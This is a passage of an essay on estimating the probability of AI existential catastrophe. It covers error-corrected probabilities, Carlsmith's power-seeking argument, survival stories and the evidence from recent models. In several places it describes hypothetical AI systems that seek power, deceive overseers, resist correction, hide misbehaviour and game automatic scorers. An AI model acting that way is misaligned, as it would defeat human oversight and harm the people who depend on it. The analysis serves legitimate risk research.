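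P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies that the chance of extinction is one in a million. We think there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case we would put the risk at 5%. To find the overall risk, we multiply each estimate by the probability that it applies and add the results: 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. This is about 500 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

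The same applies when someone claims that a disaster is impossible. The first term is then zero, but the second remains. Scott Alexander made the point informally in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and said he would be much less confident than that even if he knew nothing else about the election.

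Serious mistakes are more common than one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Physicists make such mistakes too. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced the reassuring calculation about setting the atmosphere on fire, also designed the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954. The designers expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

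Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk of a particular disaster at a collider on Long Island below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. It did contain an error, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had run for five years.

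The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a safety argument is not always evidence of danger. This is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

The correction matters most when an argument gives a very low probability. If the estimated risk is 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes it. The correction also lowers extremely high estimates, so anyone who applies it to confident claims of safety has to apply it to confident claims of doom too. Suppose an argument implies that extinction is 99% likely if anyone builds superintelligence, but has a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case we would put the risk at 10%. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%.

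A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, they gave three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous ones fail. The first was that such a hole would quickly evaporate. The second was that if it didn't evaporate, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either. In that case, black holes made in the collider could be dangerous only if those made by cosmic rays were too, and cosmic rays strike the Earth all the time without destroying it. The third was that if stable, neutral black holes could quickly destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made similar ones that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

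If the earlier calculation rested on two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, both would be unsound only once in 10,000 times. If the risk in that case were still 5%, the overall probability would fall from 0.05% to about six in a million. But if both arguments relied on the same false assumption, they would fail together, so the second would add little. RAND's arguments about separate weapons are less independent than they look, because they all assume that an AI would use something like the weapons people know about.

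### Whether any fear can survive the correction

A critic could object that this method makes it impossible to refute any fear. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If we always allow a 1% chance that the proof is flawed, and put the risk at 5% in that case, dropping the pencil still has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint about longtermists, who think our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he criticises them for answering doubts about their claims by saying that even a 1% chance would be enough. His counterexample is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Bold claims about the future exclude one another,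 so at most a hundred of them could have a 1% chance each, and most must be very improbable.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration. He also thought the carols far less credible than the claims Thorstad was criticising. They partly agree here, since both would have to compare how plausible the claims are, and Thorstad is right that writing down 1% doesn't do that.

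The 5% in the earlier calculation has to be justified separately for the same reason. A sensible starting point is the probability someone assigned before hearing the argument. If they thought extinction had a 3% chance, an argument that completely excludes it but has a 1% chance of being unsound leaves 0.03%. The correction preserves only a fraction of the earlier worry, so it can't turn a groundless worry, such as fear of a falling pencil, into a serious one. The main exception is when finding the flaw reveals a danger, as when engineers discover that they left out a reaction.

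Ord and colleagues answer the pencil case by saying that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel less neatly for AI, because people have described mechanisms by which a superintelligence might cause extinction, and experiments can test parts of them. But building AI might also prevent disasters, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic, so anyone using the correction to argue against building it has to consider both possibilities.

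*Advancing Certainty*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who try hard to be rational often overcorrect for overconfidence. Its example is Yudkowsky's remark that he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Very low probabilities are sometimes justified. Lottery companies can rely on them because they know how the draw works and how many tickets they have sold, but nobody knows nearly as much about superintelligence.

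According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped write the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. His arguments could not justify so small a number, because the chance that he had made some mistake was much larger, but they may have justified running the collider.

Another version of the objection is that the method leads to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can win any argument by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those claims have no reliable basis. But even a small risk can be worth taking seriously. As Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, people routinely guard against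 risks of one in a million. That is about the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, and many cyclists wear a helmet. The risk in the earlier calculation, one in 2,000, is 500 times as large.

The correction could also be mistaken. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong to raise it, the probability would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Doubting the method therefore doesn't restore confidence in the original figure unless the doubt is very strong.

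### Existential outcomes without a catastrophe

Excluding extinction can also give false comfort if people forget that humanity could lose control without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into a part that includes a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that doesn't. They count extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential outcomes. If C is the catastrophe and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after it happens, then:

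P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

The part without a catastrophe could come from gradual delegation, which some researchers call enfeeblement. Each decision to rely on an AI system might be reasonable, but people could slowly lose the ability to challenge the systems, replace them or change their goals. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, and that it becomes existential only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take back control and the loss greatly reduces what humanity could become.

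Their equation follows from the rules of probability. They don't put numbers into it, but the invented example can supply some. Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points for permanent loss of control come from gradual delegation, and that the other 2 follow a catastrophe. Adding those 2 points to the 12 for recoverable catastrophe and the 3 for extinction gives a 17% chance of a catastrophe. Humanity recovers in 12 of those 17 points, so Q is about 71%. The total existential risk is then 8%, of which 5 points include a catastrophe and 3 come from gradual delegation.

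Showing that some people would always survive would not change the 3% probability of the gradual outcome. It might not reduce the other 5% either, since the survivors might live under machine rule forever or never rebuild. Preventing every catastrophe that kills millions would still leave the 3%, unless the same measures also helped people keep control over what they delegate. Evidence that AI will never be capable enough to run a society without human help would reduce both probabilities.

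The division doesn't show that either part is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence, and that severe damage doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Permanence is especially hard to show for the gradual part. Researchers could measure whether people still overrule AI systems and whether institutions can replace those systems, but even if people had not regained control after 50 years, they might still do so later.

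Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that Q can fall when the world becomes safer. Suppose better pandemic defences cut the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 12% to 4% and the chance of extinction from 3% to 2%. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 17% to 8%, and total existential risk falls from 8% to 7%. But if a catastrophe does happen, the chance that it ends in extinction or permanent loss of control rises from about 29% to 50%. Someone who looked only at how catastrophes end would think the defences had made things worse.

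## Estimating the risk from survival stories and from destruction stories

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). Each figure reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond. Some researchers make their judgement easier to check by dividing the question into smaller ones. They can list the steps that would lead to disaster, or list the ways humanity might survive and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. The two methods should give the same answer, but they are open to different mistakes.

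### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the first method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
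2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use meet situations in which they do seek power, with serious effects.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
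6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about 5%. Six premises at 60% each would give 4.7%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He first wrote the report in 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

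Carlsmith's estimate covers only disasters in which misaligned systems seek power. It excludes those in which AI gives the wrong people power and those in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter quotes him as saying that he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. The commenter objects that 5% still means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seems "an awful lot of confidence", but gives no reason to prefer any particular higher figure.

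Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities and allow for two routes to disaster:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
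- p₃ is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p₄ is the probability that, if its goals are good at first, it is not "corrigible". A corrigible AI corrects its goals when new information shows they are mistaken, and keeps them from going astray as it improves itself.

The first term covers an AI that is misaligned when it takes over. The second covers one that starts well but later goes wrong, for example because the rapid growth it manages has unforeseen side effects, and then resists any change of course.

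If all four probabilities are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Very different beliefs can produce nearly the same total. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but puts takeover at 30%, misalignment at 30% and a lack of corrigibility at 50%, gets about 20%. Growiec and Prettner match sets of numbers like these to the published P(doom) of well-known people, but they warn that the numbers are their own illustrations and that they know of no expert estimates of the four parts. Their formula can show what a person might have to believe to arrive at 20%, but it can't show whether 20% is right.

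The second term is also too pessimistic in one respect. It counts every AI that resists correction as a disaster, but resistance does harm only if the AI's goals turn out to need correcting. If half of these systems never needed correction, the total in the 50% example would fall from 19% to 16%. However, Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and say the full risk is therefore greater.

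### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start with the ways humanity could survive AI. Critics often dismiss accounts of how AI could destroy humanity as speculative, but accounts of how humanity will escape may be just as speculative, so the three philosophers want optimists to provide them. They describe four survival stories covering the next few thousand years.

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Some people expect this because they doubt, as Pinker does, that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. Others think larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI systems could help improve AI, and that superintelligence may not be necessary for a catastrophe, because millions of human-level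 systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be dangerous enough. A shortage of data might delay progress for decades, but this survival story requires barriers that last for millennia.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI more powerful. The main obstacle is that developers are racing each other. Each could gain a great deal by continuing, while everyone bears the risk, so developers may not agree to stop even if they recognize the danger. An accident could change that, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and governments have not banned the machines responsible. Even where an accident has held a technology back, nobody knows whether the effect could last a thousand years.

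In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI arrives but has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity. It would not have to be kind, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But AI systems and people would probably compete for scarce resources and for control of the systems themselves. Companies also want AI workers that will advance one group's interests against another's, so developers are already training systems to take part in human conflicts. Developers would also replace an indifferent AI with a more useful one, as Yudkowsky argues.

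In the oversight story, some powerful systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes a constant yearly risk. If better safeguards halved it every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that progress would be so steady. They expect new abilities to get ahead of the safeguards from time to time, and developers who achieve safety to take the opportunity to build something more powerful.

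To calculate P(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming each time that the earlier stories have failed. The table gives five of their examples. The percentages under each story are the chances that it succeeds.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
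| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each survival story as the pessimist, but the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the difference in the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist (99.99%) as for the pessimist (34%).

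### How confident an optimist has to be

Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles they describe make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, which leaves a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, this person must think that alignment or oversight would then save humanity at least 75% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

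That is less demanding than it sounds. Alignment and oversight together provide 75% protection if each has an even chance of working, and the two plateaus provide 80% if each has a chance of about 55%. Giving all four stories a 53% chance puts the risk just under 5%. Keeping it under 1% takes about 68% for each story, and under 0.1% takes about 82%. The argument is therefore a good one against people who call the danger negligible, but it gives little reason to doubt an estimate of 3% or 4%.

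Optimists can also go wrong by forgetting that each figure assumes the earlier stories have failed. By the time humanity depends on oversight, powerful AI exists and has goals that conflict with ours, so it may be trying to deceive its overseers. A 50% chance of catching it may be too high. If oversight failed 90% of the time, the moderate optimist's estimate of the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

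### An upper bound and a lower bound

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, admires the survival-story method but thinks it could easily overestimate the risk. In his reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, he points out that the calculation counts every future outside the four stories as a disaster. If there are other ways to survive, the true risk is lower.

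Dung's main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, a large share of them misaligned. In that world, nothing has stopped AI from advancing, and people may no longer be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity survives anyway, because any system that tried to take control would face others about as powerful as itself. Dung compares this to people today. No single person can destroy humanity, and a large group that wanted to would find it hard to organise.

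Cappelen and colleagues mentioned a stable conflict among misaligned systems and treated it as an extreme case of oversight. Dung thinks the label makes no difference, because if people weren't thinking about rival AI systems when they estimated the chance that oversight would work, their estimate doesn't account for such a conflict. He likewise rejects a catch-all story, "humanity survives in some other way", because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of.

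Rivalry among AI systems may not protect people well. Growiec and Prettner expect one system to dominate eventually, because it could run copies of itself on all the available hardware and small advantages would compound. Even if a balance of power among the systems lasted, they think people would lose power and resources. The systems could also divide the world among themselves, or fight the sort of war that Christiano considers the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover.

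Still, Dung only needs to show that the four stories could miss something. The effect on the estimate depends on what they miss. If rivalry among AI systems had a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. If it had a 50% chance, the estimate would fall to about 3%. One missing story changes the estimate less than the disagreements in the table do, though several might change it a lot.

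Estimates built from destruction stories have the opposite weakness, because they leave out disasters nobody thought of. Dung suggests adding up the probabilities of as many separate stories as possible, without counting the same future twice. For example, suppose misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and human misuse of AI would cause one in 4% of the remaining futures. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%, and any further story would raise it.

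Dung therefore treats the total from destruction stories as a lower bound on the risk and the figure from survival stories as an upper bound. If a researcher got 5% from destruction stories and 20% from survival stories, the risk should lie between them, and considering more stories of both kinds would narrow the gap. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

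A person who answers "50%" to every question gets this contradiction. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives 19%, which should be a lower bound, while the four survival stories give 6.25%, which should be an upper bound. Differences in what the researchers count as doom might explain part of the gap, but the person should also conclude that 50% is a substantial claim rather than a neutral answer, and that its consequences depend on what the questions are.

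Dung's bounds still hold if some stories are missing, but they can fail if the numbers are wrong. If Carlsmith overestimated how hard it is to build safe systems, the true risk could be below his 5% even though he left some disasters out. The two estimates also have to be about the same outcome. Carlsmith's argument is about permanent disempowerment, whereas Cappelen and colleagues exclude futures with a mere loss of control, and a lower bound that includes those futures can't be compared with an upper bound that excludes them. The difference in periods matters less, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens within a few thousand years. The longer period can therefore make the upper bound looser but not false.

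### The multiple-stage fallacy

Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a probability of 50% would put the risk at only 1.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is making something look improbable by dividing it into many steps. People rarely like to say that a step is 99% likely, so they choose moderate numbers, and the product of many moderate numbers is always small. If a disaster has a true probability of 90% and requires ten steps, the steps must average about 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% for any step would put the disaster at no more than 60%, and one who never goes above 80% would put it at no more than 11%.

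Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps gives exactly the probability that they all happen, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because the first bean reveals the colour of the rest. Someone who used one in three for every draw would wrongly conclude that the chance is almost zero.

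The steps to an AI disaster could be linked in a similar way, though less tightly. If companies had already released systems that seek power, that would suggest that competition had overcome their caution and that they were less likely to stop in time. A forecaster who judges the later steps by how careful companies were originally expected to be will underestimate the overall probability of disaster. One forum writer found signs that Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too, which could happen if they based several answers on the same few assumptions. The writer added that the data deserved almost no trust.

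Carlsmith accepts that the problem is real, but in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replies that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. He also restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%. The premises were that building the systems becomes feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity. He calls this a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

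The check is more independent if other people divide the argument into steps themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for instance, includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. The number of steps shouldn't change the answer, so if it does, whoever made the estimates has misjudged at least one step.

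The survival-story method is open to the same mistake because it also multiplies probabilities. Someone who never says that a safeguard is more than 80% likely to fail can't get a P(doom) above 41% from four safeguards, even if the situation is hopeless. Reluctance to give high probabilities of failure can therefore make a survival-story estimate too low, even though overlooking survival stories makes it too high.

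### Many routes to ruin

Soares thinks it is more natural to see survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity needs ten successes and each has an 80% chance, the same multiplication that made disaster look unlikely gives humanity only an 11% chance of surviving.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's steps encourage low estimates because they are about avoiding a catastrophe. The reviewer would prefer to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That question is useful because people could get through to 2070 and still be in danger. But lasting safety requires more than avoiding disaster until then, so a higher probability of failing to reach it doesn't show that Carlsmith's probability of disaster by 2070 is too low.

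Lists of things that must go right can mislead in the same way as lists of things that must go wrong. One general method of training taught computer programs to handle hands, birds, colour and composition well enough to make pleasing pictures. A sceptic might once have argued that no program would ever do this, because it would surely fail at one of them. One advance in alignment might likewise solve several problems at once. The comparison is imperfect because developers learned from a great many bad pictures that did no harm, and they might not survive as many failures with superintelligence.

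People can also exaggerate a risk by adding up many routes to it. Suppose someone lists 20 separate ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 2% chance. The total is 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been 10%. An error of one and a half percentage points on each route is easy to make and hard to notice.

Another forum writer combines the two patterns by treating the danger from any one AI project as a series of steps, and the danger from all projects together as a list of routes. For the first project to build AGI, the writer's estimates were:

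- a 35% chance that the system pursues goals in a way that would give it reasons to take over if it were misaligned
- a 25% chance that its makers then fail to align it
- a 75% chance that it then gains access to resources in the real world
- an 80% chance that it is then powerful enough to cause doom

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 5.25%. Much more pessimistic estimates of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give 45%, so even then the first project would probably not destroy humanity.

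But other projects would follow, and humanity would have to survive all of them. The writer put the overall risk at about 25%. Five projects, each with an independent risk of 5.25%, would carry a combined risk of about 24% (1 − 0.9475⁵). In reality the risks would be connected. If the first few projects succeed because alignment is easy, later ones will probably succeed too, and aligned systems could help people monitor new ones. Disaster is therefore not inevitable even with many projects, but the risk from the whole series can be much higher than the risk from the first.

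### Whether averages exaggerate the risk

One entrant in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, set out to "dissolve" much of the risk by looking at how widely estimates vary. The entrant surveyed 42 people from online forums, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree, about each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. A straightforward calculation from their answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The entrant then made 5,000 artificial forecasts by choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and one kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

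The forecasts are so often low because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total unchanged. The author took the approach from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no alien civilisations, because the average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that ours is the only one.

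The essay is right about the spread of the forecasts, but 1.6% is not the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 50%. Our risk is the ordinary average, 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 9%, which would lead us to take far too little care. It can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' opinions, but it does not measure the risk to someone who is unsure which world they are in. The ordinary average of the artificial forecasts was still around 15%.

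Choosing each answer separately also breaks any connection between the steps. A respondent who thinks alignment is hard may have reasons to think that escaped systems are hard to stop, but the artificial forecasts combine that person's view of alignment with another respondent's view of escape. The author acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to this. A "low-risk world" in the simulation is only a mixture of forum users' opinions, so the number of such worlds is weak evidence of how safe the real world is.

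The essay is more useful as a guide to what researchers should find out. A 15% risk could mean that the danger is moderate whatever the facts turn out to be, or that some unknown fact makes it either very small or very large. In the second case, discovering that fact would be very valuable. In the survey, the most informative question about uncontrolled AI was whether people could contain a system that was trying to disempower them. Respondents who didn't call themselves experts put the chance of failure at about 50%, while self-described experts put it at 75%.

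## What AI systems have done so far and which view it supports

People were arguing about AI catastrophe long before any AI system could do much harm, but they can now check some of their predictions against real systems. An observation favours one view over another only if it was more likely under the first view than under the second. Pinker expected AI tools to keep improving without developing a desire for power. Yudkowsky and Soares expected training to produce systems that pursue goals nobody chose. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI capabilities to improve much faster than people adopted them for real work, and thought ordinary safeguards could deal with most accidents.

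### Predictions from before language models

The main theories of AI catastrophe are older than ChatGPT, and some critics think language models have refuted them. One critic is the blogger Roko, an early follower of the movement that Yudkowsky helped to start, who now calls it "wrong about all of its core claims". Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* reproduces his list of nine claims. He answers seven and marks the other two as pending, so he has not yet shown that all nine are wrong. The pending claims are that people must settle deep questions of philosophy before building any AI, and that nobody can stop users from tricking AI systems into ignoring their safeguards.

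The case against concern about AI catastrophe is most convincing on human values. Some early writers feared that a weak AI would not understand what people value, so nobody could teach it to care, and that a strong AI would understand but reject the lesson. Language models learned a great deal about human values from human writing while they were still worse than people at most work. That is strong evidence against the early argument, but much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's present one, in which the machine understands people perfectly well and doesn't care about them.

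Roko is also right to reject the most extreme version of rapid self-improvement. Early writers imagined a program in somebody's basement rewriting itself into a superintelligence within hours and killing everyone before morning. AI has instead improved through enormous and rising spending on data and computing power, which makes that scenario very unlikely. But large companies could still use AI to build better AI over months or years, and several are trying to.

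His claims about training are weaker. Roko argues that machine learning works because it favours the simplest rule that fits the training data, so a model is unlikely to learn a perverse rule, such as behaving well only until its release. But the simplest rule may not be the one the developers want. If they reward a model whenever an automatic scorer passes its work, "get past the scorer" fits those rewards at least as well as "do the work honestly". Roko also says that a model can't resist correction, because developers can change its internal numbers regardless of its goals. That helps only if they know something is wrong, and a model could avoid correction by hiding its misbehaviour. He also infers that alignment is the easier part of building AI because companies spend far less on it, but they might spend less because it earns them less.

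Some alignment researchers reply to critics like Roko that current models are weak evidence about later ones. The old arguments were about systems that can plan around human opposition, as people can. These researchers agree that early language models showed little sign of this ability, and conclude that those models were never the dangerous kind. They argue that developers trying to make AI more capable would eventually remove the limits that had kept it safe, and that people used to thinking of language models as harmless might not notice.

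If the good behaviour of today's models doesn't show how later systems will behave, as this reply holds, then their bad behaviour doesn't either, so people who rely on the reply can't treat every misbehaving chatbot as confirmation of the theory. Some of these people also predicted that companies could make language models a thousand times larger without producing real agents or major discoveries. By 2026, agents built on language models were running projects that lasted for days, and OpenAI's systems had solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. The distinction between harmless language models and dangerous planners has blurred, so the behaviour of present systems is now better evidence for both sides than it used to be.

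### Whether progress has stalled

After the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, some people concluded that AI progress had stalled. The best-known way to check is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people two hours, and it may complete the others in far less time.

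METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that leading models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be about ten times as long after a year. Anyone who expected progress to stop soon after GPT-5 was wrong, at least about work that a computer can check.

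Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because capability has no unit like a degree of temperature, so equal steps on a benchmark need not be equal steps in ability. He is right that this makes the shape of the curve of AI progress hard to interpret. But even without a unit, it is clear that models can now do things last year's models could not, which is enough to refute the claim that progress has stopped.

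The models have done much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Kapoor said the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

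The gap may be even wider in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also used METR's results and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models that has risen steadily for years, to estimate how long a task models should be able to handle. Those estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The forecasts in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long.

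Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but may be new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that METR knew this and that the *AI 2027* team expected a gap, but a tenfold difference is not enough to explain a 33-fold or 100-fold gap. If real task lengths doubled every four months, a 100-fold gap would take a little over two years to close. Naam finds that real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the gap has been widening.

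He and the blogger Zvi therefore reach opposite judgments of *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi looks at how much AI speeds up AI research and estimates that the world is several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. Both could be right, because *AI 2027* makes predictions about both the pace of research and how long AI can work unaided in a real job. So far, its predictions have done well on the first and badly on the second. The second matters because the scenario depends on AI systems eventually doing the research with little human help.

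Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the past year well, since they expected progress in AI to far outpace its usefulness. The year provides little evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they argue that superintelligence would be deadly whenever it came.

### Signs that were missing in 2025

Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tried to judge the concern by what had actually happened. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, named three things that the theory of AI catastrophe requires and that nobody had observed by November 2025:

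- AI systems improving themselves, repeatedly and without human direction
- AI systems showing strategic awareness of their own accord
- lethal misalignment that nobody can fix

The mathematician I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965. El Louadi argued that sixty years without such a machine should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon, and that talk of superintelligence distracts them from surveillance and concentrated corporate power. He conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

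Some of El Louadi's evidence could not have revealed a sudden jump in AI progress. One chart shows progress as a smooth line, but he drew it by using a formula to convert growth in computing power into expected performance, so it would have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. Another shows annual spending on research and development rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a standard test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reads this as diminishing returns, but the test's maximum score is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it.

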